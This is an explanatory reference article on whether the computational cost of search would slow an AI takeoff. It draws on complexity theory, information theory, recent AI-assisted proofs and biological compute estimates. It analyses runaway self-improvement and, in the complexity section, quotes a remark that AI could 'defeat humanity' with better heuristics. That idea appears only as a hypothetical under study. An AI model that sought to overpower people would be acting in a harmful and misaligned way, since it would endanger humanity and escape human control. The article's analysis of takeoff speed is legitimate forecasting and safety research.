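# Would a need for costly search slow AI takeoff?

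## What does it mean for thinking to depend on search, and why would it affect takeoff?

Search, in artificial intelligence, means generating candidate answers, actions or designs and keeping the ones that score well. Computer scientists have treated it as a central part of intelligence since the 1940s, and the strongest AI systems today do some form of it, either while developers train them or while they work on a user's question. Search often takes a lot of computation, because even the discarded candidates use some. This matters to a dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. An AI that improves itself might still improve slowly if better AI can only come from a long search that uses a lot of computation, but it might improve very fast if most of that computation is avoidable.

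### Locks, chess and riddles

Someone who has forgotten the code of a bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits each faces 10,000 possible settings and will try about 5,000 of them, on average, before the lock opens. The settings are the candidates, and a tug on the shackle is the test. Selection is the part of search that decides which candidates to keep, based on how they scored. Trial and error is search with little guidance: you can learn about a candidate only by trying it, and a failure gives almost no hint about what to try next. Search waste is the effort (in a computer, computation) spent on candidates that are then discarded, such as the thousands of failed settings here.

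Now suppose each of the lock's dials clicks when it reaches the right digit. The owner can solve the dials one at a time, in about 22 tries on average and never more than 40. The number of possible codes hasn't changed, but the average number of tries has fallen more than two hundredfold because the clicks reveal partial progress.

Chess has too many possible lines of play to check them all. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. Over a 40-move game that makes 10^120 lines of play, and a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon instead proposed looking a few moves ahead, scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula (a queen counts for nine pawns, and a doubled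 pawn subtracts half a point), and picking the move with the best score, assuming the opponent replies well. The simplest version examines every move to a fixed depth. A more selective version follows only the promising lines, so that the machine "does not waste its time in totally pointless variations" (quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy* page).

Language models can search in prose by writing a chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning text that comes before an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. In hindsight, the text about pencils and candles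 was search waste, but nobody could have told the model beforehand which two candidates to skip without giving away the answer.

### Early roots

In 1948, Alan Turing wrote that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search", a passage quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming. He had three kinds in mind: intellectual search by a single mind, evolutionary search for combinations of genes that survive, and cultural search by a whole community.

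Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned the idea into a general hypothesis in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They defined a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that a system solves problems by generating structures and progressively modifying them until one passes the test. A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what to try next. They generalised the hypothesis from twenty years of programs and psychology experiments, and didn't claim to have proved it.

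The number of branches in such a process can grow exponentially. If every step opens B options and the search goes D steps deep, there are B^D branches at the bottom. Six steps with 30 options each give 729 million branches, but only 729 if the search considers just three good options at each step. Newell and Simon saw averting this explosion as the task of intelligence. Grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches, yet they played better than the chess programs of the time, which sometimes explored a million or more. Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to problem solving, but that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. Their lecture therefore gives only partial support to the view that intelligence must require a lot of computation, because it also explains how intelligent systems can search very little.

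### Three places where the cost can fall

Building a mind can take search. Natural selection produced the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, during which most variants left no lasting trace. AI developers build a model by training it, and training compute is the total computation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Not all of training is search in the sense used here. In pre-training, where a model learns from enormous quantities of text and images, each step slightly adjusts one network rather than producing many rival networks and discarding most of them. Reinforcement learning is much closer to search, because the model tries things and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well they scored.

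Running a mind can take search as well. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways to use more inference compute, the computation used each time someone runs a trained model: extending one line of reasoning, generating several complete answers, or exploring a branching structure of partial ones. Building and running are hard to separate in practice, because developers train models to search. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) says that training rewarded the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 for correct final answers, which encouraged it to use its chain of thought as a hidden search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from extra computation at the time of use and from refinements after pre-training, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more training data.

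Finding the methods for building and running AI also depends on search. Researchers propose a change, run an experiment and drop what fails, and the experiments use chips and take months. Newell and Simon said their field was repeating, on a large scale, the generate-and-test cycle of its own programs.

Search can take a lot of resources in one of these places whether or not it does in the other two. A chess program that examines every move to a fixed depth is easy to build but takes a huge amount of computation to run. The human brain came from an immensely long evolutionary search, yet it recognises a friend's face at a glance, on about the power of a dim light bulb. And an expensive research programme may end in a few lines of code that everybody else can copy for free.

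A program can also search less if more computation goes into training it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while the leading conventional program, Stockfish, examined about 70 million. AlphaZero still won, because extensive training had given it a much better sense of which moves were worth examining. (Stockfish's strength also shows that Newell and Simon were too pessimistic about fast machines with modest judgement.) But AlphaZero did not necessarily use less computation, even though it examined 875 times fewer positions, because each one required a pass through a large neural network, which takes vastly more arithmetic than Stockfish's hand-written scoring formula.

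Amortisation means training a network to give directly the answers that a search would have found, so that the search need not be repeated. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by imitating the results of its own searches. The word comes from accounting, where it means spreading a large cost over many uses. If each search takes s units of compute, and a network takes F units to train and c units each time it is used, the network takes less compute overall after F/(s − c) problems. With a search of 100 units, a million units of training and one unit per use, that happens after roughly 10,000 problems. In a related method called distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another that is stronger or takes more compute to run. Distillation needs an existing model to imitate, so it spreads abilities more readily than it creates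 them.

### The argument for a slow takeoff, and its mirror image

Takeoff speed means how long takeoff lasts, but definitions of its start and end differ. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the argument about search mostly concerns that period. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis in which takeoff begins earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends when it could readily automate 100%.

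Takeoff could be fast because AI can help to make better AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capabilities that might follow once AI systems can design and build more capable successors. A software intelligence explosion is the version in which progress keeps accelerating although the stock of chips stays fixed, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers it plausible. With chips fixed, everything depends on getting more out of the same computation. The argument from search is that there isn't much more to get, or that getting it takes a long time:

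1. Intelligence needs search. Whatever solves a hard new problem has to generate candidates and discard most of them.
2. Search is costly. Candidates multiply as problems get harder, and testing each one takes computation or time.
3. The cost cannot be avoided, either by cleverer algorithms or by reusing old results.
4. Therefore an AI that tries to improve itself must pay the cost again for every improvement, and self-improvement is slow.

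Premise 1 is easy to accept if "search" is defined broadly. Newell and Simon counted solving a simple linear equation as search, although each step leads directly to the next and no attempts are discarded. But that kind of search takes little computation, so premise 2 is false of it. For the argument to work, "search" must have the same meaning throughout and refer only to search that takes a lot of computation.

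The conclusion also requires that research itself take a lot of search. If AIs only need a lot of compute to think at run time, that slows research indirectly, because a fixed stock of chips can run fewer AI researchers. Even if research does take a lot of search, progress could still speed up if the amount needed per improvement stayed constant. Suppose every doubling of an AI's efficiency took the same amount of search. The AI would complete each search twice as fast as the last, so the doublings would come at shrinking intervals, even if the first had taken a great deal of compute. For takeoff to be slow, the amount of search per improvement has to grow at least about as fast as the AI's search speed.

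The conclusion depends most on premise 3, and reversing that premise reverses the conclusion. Suppose an AI system discards 999 of every 1,000 candidates it generates, and a better method would need only ten candidates to find an equally good answer. The same chips could then do a hundred times as much work, and a capable AI could make this improvement quickly, without waiting for factories. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* points out that developers can use improved algorithms almost immediately to train better AIs, while improved chip designs take a long time to produce at scale. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates a sudden takeoff with a similar idea, a single key insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into something truly intelligent. Today's AI's reliance on costly search therefore supports a slow takeoff if the cost is necessary and a fast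 one if it isn't, so it is evidence for neither until we know which is true.

The opposite argument, that inefficient search leaves room for improvement, also has weaknesses. The room is limited, because a system that has cut its search from 1,000 candidates to ten can gain at most another factor of ten by cutting further. People or AIs also have to find the better method, and that research is itself a search.

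### Three answers

On one view, called irreducible search, each new hard problem requires a large search whatever the algorithm, as a well-made lock does. Newell and Simon described the extreme case, in which solutions are scattered at random among the candidates and no system can show more intelligence than another in finding them, though one may be luckier. They thought real problems usually have some pattern to exploit. Whether a system must still search a lot after exploiting that pattern is partly a question for complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require.

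Another answer is that thinking depends on search whose results can be reused. The search has to happen only once, and the result can then be stored or learned and used with little effort, just as the owner of the bicycle lock can write down the code after finding it. The 1975 lecture similarly attributes a chess master's skill largely to something like 50,000 remembered patterns, which let recognition replace search. How much reuse speeds up takeoff depends on how widely a stored result applies. According to *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay that describes itself as exploratory and unconfident, algorithmic progress could bring a fast takeoff if one efficient general method works across all practical domains, because getting better in one domain would then help everywhere. If general intelligence is instead a bundle of narrow skills, an AI would have to learn each domain separately,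 and takeoff would be much slower. For evidence of narrowness, the essay relies on the human brain, where damage to one region can destroy the ability to tell faces apart while leaving object recognition mostly intact. As a counterexample, it notes that people born blind use their visual cortex to read braille.

The last answer, removable waste, is that most of the computation now spent on search is due to poor algorithms and can be eliminated. For example, in an old puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 tiles, each two squares in size. A program could try every arrangement and fail. Or it could use the fact that the missing corners are the same colour while every tile covers one square of each colour, which proves that no arrangement works. Newell and Simon discussed this example but added that the search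 may only have moved, from the space of possible tilings to the space of possible ways of looking at the board.

The answers can all be true of different problems, or of different parts of the same problem. A strong chess player, for example, skips pointless lines, recognises familiar positions, and still has to calculate when the position is new. The mix of these that matters for takeoff is the one in AI research, and it also matters whether that mix changes as the easier improvements run out.

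## Does complexity theory show that intelligence must be expensive?

In early 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam argued, in two guest posts for Charlie Stross, that an AI could not raise its own intelligence very fast because each further step would be much harder than the last. He drew on complexity theory, particularly how steeply the work can grow with the size of a problem. If the argument holds, irreducible search follows from mathematics and no future algorithm can avoid it. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised both posts and offered a rebuttal. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the posts at length and attacks them.

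### Naam's argument

Naam starts from computational chemistry. Chemists get trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the system. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows with the square of the system's size, so a system ten times larger needs a hundred times the computation.

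Naam then supposes, by analogy, that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it can do twice as much research. But under an N² rule, twice the research yields a successor only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. "That's not escape velocity," Naam writes. The second post describes a reader's spreadsheet in which intelligence leveled off under almost any assumption of non-linear difficulty.

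Gwern objects that this cannot be literally right, since the AI could copy itself and so "design" a successor 100% as intelligent with little effort. The 70% figure also assumes that the AI has less time than its makers had. Suppose the team is at level 1 and supplies one unit of effort a year. Under the N² rule, it needs four years to build an AI at level 2. That AI supplies two units a year, and Naam's 70% is what it can achieve in one year. If it has four years, as the team did, it supplies eight units and builds an AI at level 2.8, about 40% above itself. The next AI is at level 3.4 and the one after that at 3.7, and later ones approach level 4 but never pass it. Intelligence levels off, but only because every AI starts from scratch and has the same four years, whereas real AI developers keep their predecessors' code, data and results.

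DragonGod, a writer on the forum LessWrong, named a similar idea in *The Hard Intelligence Hypothesis and Its Bearing on Succession Induced Foom* (2022). "Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway in intelligence, here one in which each AI builds a smarter successor. The hypothesis is that the difficulty of designing more intelligent agents rises so steeply that this chain need not run away. The outcome depends on how steeply the difficulty rises, and basic calculus gives the thresholds.

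### How steep does the difficulty have to be?

The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose that reaching level I takes a total of I^p units of research effort, counted from the very beginning, and that each AI inherits all earlier work. The exponent p measures how steeply the difficulty rises, and Naam's N² rule corresponds to p = 2. An AI at level I supplies effort at rate I. Total effort E equals I^p, so it grows at the rate dE/dt = pI^(p−1) × dI/dt. Setting that equal to I gives

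dI/dt = I^(2−p) / p

The table shows how many years each doubling takes, starting from level 1. (The "year" is an arbitrary unit, so only the pattern along each row matters.)

| p | Level 1 to 2 | Level 2 to 4 | Level 4 to 8 | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | Runs away within a year |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | With the square of time |
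| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Linear |
| 3 | 4.5 | 18 | 72 | With the square root of time |

Once AIs build on earlier work, then, Naam's own assumption gives steady linear growth. Naam is right that steep difficulty prevents a runaway, but it doesn't make intelligence stall. Tom Davidson, quoted in *the ai explosion might never happen*, calls it a "software singularity" when doublings come faster and faster, and a "software fizzle" when they come slower and slower. A fizzle in this sense can still carry AI far past human level.

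The model simplifies a lot by treating intelligence as a single number equal to research speed, keeping p constant, and assuming that research never waits for experiments or chips. But it does show that a mathematical argument for slow takeoff would have to establish that p is well above 1 for AI research. Naam offers only an analogy with chemistry. Researchers have tried to measure 1/p, the returns to research effort, directly.

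### What theorists mean by a hard problem

A problem is in the complexity class P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as N² or N³. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel*, give the example of deciding whether the player about to move in the board game Settlers of Catan can win that turn.

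An N² problem is in P, so Naam's main example doesn't involve this kind of hardness. But Naam adds that the difficulty of raising intelligence might be exponential, as it is for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips. A well-known method that reuses the best routes through smaller groups of cities takes only around 400 million steps, so nearly all the work of checking every trip is unnecessary. However, the work still roughly doubles with each extra city, and 60 cities take more than 10^21 steps.

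Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Basu and Sabin described the question as still open on 28 November 2026, but AI is getting closer to settling it. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says this was long considered a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP. A day later, he wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

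Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in a neural network, can be done in fewer steps than the schoolbook method uses, but there is a limit to how far the exponent can fall. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's model found a method with exponent 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can have a lower one. It is unclear how much AI developers will gain, because the exponent ignores constant factors, and earlier methods with very low exponents were too slow for matrices of any practical size.

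### Averaging over every possible problem

Another theorem seems to count against clever search in general. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, provided that no method tests the same candidate twice. For example, three candidates that each score 0 or 1 can be scored in eight ways. Whatever order a method uses, and however it reacts to what it finds, it finds its first 1 on the first try in four of the eight cases, on the second try in two and on the third in one. The remaining case has no 1 to find.

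The theorem is correct, but almost all of the cases in that average have no pattern, so a method can't use the scores it has already seen to predict the rest. With 10,000 candidates, there are 2^10,000 ways to assign them scores of zero or one, and computer programs shorter than 1,000 bits can describe fewer than 2^1,000 of those. Practical problems usually do have patterns. Moving one city by a mile barely changes the best round trip, and a slightly thicker bridge is usually about as strong as the original. DragonGod argues similarly in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* that a general intelligence has to be efficient only in the domains that occur in reality. The essay contrasts random search with binary search, which halves an ordered list at each step. In a list of a million entries, binary search needs about 20 checks instead of half a million.

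Wolpert and Macready's result implies that a method can beat blind search only if its built-in assumptions fit the problems it is used to solve. Supplying those assumptions, as evolution did for the brain and training does for a neural network, can itself take a lot of search.

### From hard problems to weak AI

Gwern reconstructs the complexity argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes such as the NP-hard problems.
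2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It would follow that AIs, singly or together, will not change much. Gwern considers every one of the five questionable or false.

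Gwern disputes the opening premise on the grounds that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of the instances people meet are easy. Programmers have found provably shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities. In one planning benchmark, a program turned a satellite-scheduling task into about 70 million logical clauses and found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. It never backtracked, so it wasted almost no search on a type of problem that is intractable in theory. Fortnow and Gasarch (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, report that theorists used to treat NP-completeness (being both NP-hard and in NP) as a reason to give up and now treat it as a reason to try other approaches.

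Many problems that are hard in the worst case are easy in typical cases. Cryptography is the main exception, because cryptographers look for problems in which a randomly chosen instance is hard. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can break the widely used systems. Nobody has proved whether designing a better AI is typically easy or hard.

An agent can also settle for an approximate answer. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had found a route within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007, but closing the last fraction of a per cent can take huge amounts of computation. An AI researcher, human or otherwise, needs a better design, not the best possible one. An agent can also specialise. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs on the order of n × log(n) steps, but a method designed for numbers from a known range needs only about n. Sometimes an agent can change the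 problem, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor so that robots can always locate themselves.

The second and third premises leave out constant factors and extra resources. Two agents can face the same growth law while one runs a thousand times faster because it has better code or specialised chips. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would not need to solve NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect heuristics than ours. But how much extra computation helps depends on the problem. A million times more computation lets an agent handle a problem a thousand times larger if the work grows as N², but only 20 items larger if it grows as 2^N. So this reply is strong for the N² difficulty in Naam's example and weak for the exponential difficulty Naam also considers possible. Building more chips also takes time, which helps the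 case for a slow takeoff.

Payoffs need not be proportional to ability, which undermines the remaining premises. On Gwern's figures, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Brains show the same pattern on a larger scale. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times cleverer. Humans have about 113 times as many as a cat, and although each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, humans transformed the planet. Owners can also copy software, so even AIs no cleverer than people could change the world if there were enough of them.

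These last replies are convincing about how powerful AI could become, but they have little to do with how fast it would improve. An AI with a small advantage could become dominant but take decades to do so. Gwern grants that returns diminish and answers that the AI can acquire more computing power. That defeats the claim that AI must stay weak, but a slow takeoff is still possible if p is high and chips are scarce.

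### The Unique Games proof

One of those replies, approximation, now has a proven limit. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check.

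A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. Every constraint links two variables, and for each value of one it allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can hold together, the puzzle is easy to solve by guessing the value of one variable, following the constraints to its neighbours and beyond, and trying another value after a contradiction. This method can fail when a few constraints are wrong and nobody knows which. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the theorem as covering any pair of small fractions. With both set to 1%, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than 1%, if the set of values is large enough.

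Researchers cared about this because it settles how well fast algorithms can approximate many other problems. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm guarantees about 88% of the optimum on every network. It uses semidefinite programming, which replaces each either-or choice with an arrow in space, solves that easier problem and rounds the arrows back into choices. Fortnow's list includes proofs, independent of the Unique Games result, that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above the Goemans–Williamson fraction is NP-hard. For Vertex Cover, which asks for the fewest points that touch every link, a simple method never uses more than twice the minimum, and guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. For Min-UnCut, the counterpart of Max-Cut that minimises the links left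 inside the groups, guaranteeing any constant factor is NP-hard.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat these thresholds on every possible input, but one may still beat them on the networks that come up in practice or on a restricted type of network. For example, computers can solve Max-Cut exactly in polynomial time on networks that can be drawn flat without crossing links. The 88% guarantee still stands, and so does the near-perfect world tour, because travelling between points on a map is a different problem with much better approximations. The thresholds don't affect faster hardware or disproportionate payoffs, and they apply to human researchers as much as to machines.

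The way OpenAI obtained the proof also bears on Naam's argument, because theorem proving is one of the hard tasks in Gwern's opening premise. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put that very roughly at $100 to $1,000, and report that the model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. If a failure used as much computation as a success, each result took the equivalent of about 32 hours, including 29 spent on failed attempts. That is a lot of wasted search, but still very cheap for problems that had defeated specialists for years. The figures leave out the cost of training the model, during which much of the search may have taken place.

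### The Jacobian counterexample

Another recent result clearly shows the gap between checking and finding. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture was that it must then be reversible as a whole.

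In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map of three variables for which this is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with raising the question and Claude Fable, an AI model, with work that led to the answer. The formula fits on three lines. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so the output doesn't determine the input. A patient reader can check this by hand.

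Finding the map by brute force would have been much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that for a map of this kind, about 1,300 terms of the determinant have to vanish, while a general degree-seven polynomial in three variables has only 120 adjustable coefficients. The map consists of three such polynomials, so it has 360 coefficients, which is still far too few for a solution to be likely by chance. Even if a computer tried only whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12, a range that includes the actual counterexample, it would have more than 10^500 candidates to search.

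There is, however, a structured route to the counterexample. Tao rebuilds the map from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic splits into three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, as the counterexample requires, and the remaining task is to cut the construction down to three dimensions while keeping that property. Even here, Tao cannot fully explain geometrically why one choice of slice works well. Mathematicians worked out this explanation after they had the answer, and the finished formula doesn't show how many ideas Fable tried and dropped. But Fable can have examined only a vanishing fraction of those 10^500 candidates, so the size of a search space is a poor guide to how much computation is needed to find something in it.

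## Why is trial and error so costly, and must AI repeat what evolution did?

How much effort a search takes depends largely on how much each attempt reveals about where to look next. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The code of the four-dial bicycle lock contains about 13.3 bits, because it takes about 13.3 halvings to reduce 10,000 possibilities to one. A wrong first guess rules out only one of them, which provides about 0.00014 bits. If the dials click, the owner can find each digit within ten tries, and each digit provides about 3.3 bits.

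### Picking the best of many

Suppose a program generates N candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Its choice conveys at most log2 N bits, because that many yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the chosen candidate. The program has to double the number of candidates to gain one more bit.

Quality also rises slowly. The table assumes that quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and measures it in standard deviations. About one candidate in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

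| Candidates | Maximum information from the choice (bits) | Expected quality of the best (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

Going from ten candidates to 100 adds 90 and gains about one standard deviation, while going from 1,000 to a million adds 999,000 and gains only 1.6.

A better source of candidates greatly reduces the number that must be tried. If experience raises the average candidate by two standard deviations, the best of ten is about 3.5 standard deviations above the old average, and the old source would need roughly 3,000 candidates to match it. If experience raises the average by three, the old source would need about 200,000. But guidance can also make candidates too similar. If it raises the average by two standard deviations but halves the spread, the best of a million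 candidates is 4.4 standard deviations above the old average, compared with 4.9 without guidance.

Selection also achieves more when it is done in rounds. If the program tests 1,000 candidates in ten rounds of 100, it can make each round's candidates by varying the last winner. If the spread in quality stays the same and the variations are on average as good as the winner they came from, the final result is about 25 standard deviations above the starting average, compared with 3.2 for a single round of 1,000. Real gains are much smaller, because most random changes to a working design make it worse. Still, animal breeding works, and evolution can produce an eye, because gains accumulate over many rounds.

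### Learning from text and learning from success

A model can learn much more from each step of pre-training than from each step of reinforcement learning. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and then sees the real one. GPT-4 had about 100,000 possible tokens, so seeing the right one could give the model up to about 16 bits of information. The average is closer to 11 bits because some tokens are much more common than others. Late in training, the model can predict so much from context that only about three bits are new.

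In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes a full chain of thought before it finds out whether it succeeded. That result conveys at most one bit of information, and less if success is very likely or very unlikely. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average. Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition and a later version used about 23,000, which works out to less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens per attempt. Overall, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does, so each bit takes that many times more compute.

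Ord also gives several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either signal. Developers can give credit for partial success, which provides more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also more useful than others, since it nearly always helps to know whether a program works but rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

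A few bits can also greatly improve a model that has already learned a lot. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, 100 tokens long. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write that answer about once in 10^500 attempts. If a pre-trained model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, it needs only about ten more bits to write it every time. Reinforcement learning is therefore practical largely because pre-training already supplies good candidates.

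Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems learned one game superbly, but training on one game usually made them worse at learning another. Ord expects similar limits as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. If so, developers would have to pay for a new search in each field, though not for each problem within it. Ord also estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, although the data on this are thin, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

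### Does all knowledge begin with blind guesses?

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every genuine increase in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. One process produces variants, and another keeps the ones that work. "Blind" means that being correct doesn't make a variant more likely to appear, and that the direction of the last error doesn't guide the next attempt. Some variants can still be more likely than others. Campbell applied the idea to evolution, animal learning and human creativity.

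People rarely search by blind trial and error. Someone crossing a room looks for the furniture instead of bumping into it. Campbell replied to this objection that shortcuts such as eyesight are products of earlier blind search, and that they still involve some blind trial, but with less harmful errors. A ship's radar sends out pulses whether or not there are rocks in their path, and a wasted pulse does far less harm than a collision.

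This reply fits the reusable-search view better than the irreducible one. Even if Campbell is right about where knowledge originally comes from, the next discovery may need far less blind search than the last, because earlier discoveries guide the search. AlphaZero learned which chess moves were worth considering from millions of practice games, and it didn't need to repeat those games for each new opponent.

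Pre-training is also guided in a way that Campbell's definition of blindness excludes. After each prediction, the computer calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would have reduced the error. This takes about twice as much computation as the prediction itself. Getting the same information by trial and error would require changing the numbers slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network after each change, so a network with a billion numbers would need a billion extra runs. The calculation works because the text contains the right answer. Someone looking for a new theorem or a better chip has no right answer to compare with, so Campbell's account fits research better than pre-training.

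### What evolution and childhood cost

Evolution is the extreme case of blind search, and it eventually produced general intelligence. In a 2020 draft report forecasting when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation evolution took. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with about 10^20 alive at any moment, each doing about 10^5 FLOP per second. That makes about 10^41 FLOP in total. The estimate treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals hardly affect the total. A million chips doing 10^15 FLOP per second each would need about three trillion years to do that much computation.

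Even this figure may be too low for the computation needed to rerun evolution, because it counts only what happened inside nervous systems. A computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment. However, estimates based on how much energy animals could have used put the neural computation somewhat lower, at no more than 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP.

Cotra's other estimate from biology is based on the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 FLOP in total. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* puts the cost of that much computation at about $10 million in 2019. Cotra raised the 10^24 figure considerably, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The final median was about 10^28 FLOP, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research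 group that studies trends in AI. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 5% in the forecast and the evolution estimate 10%, and relied mostly on calculations based on neural networks.

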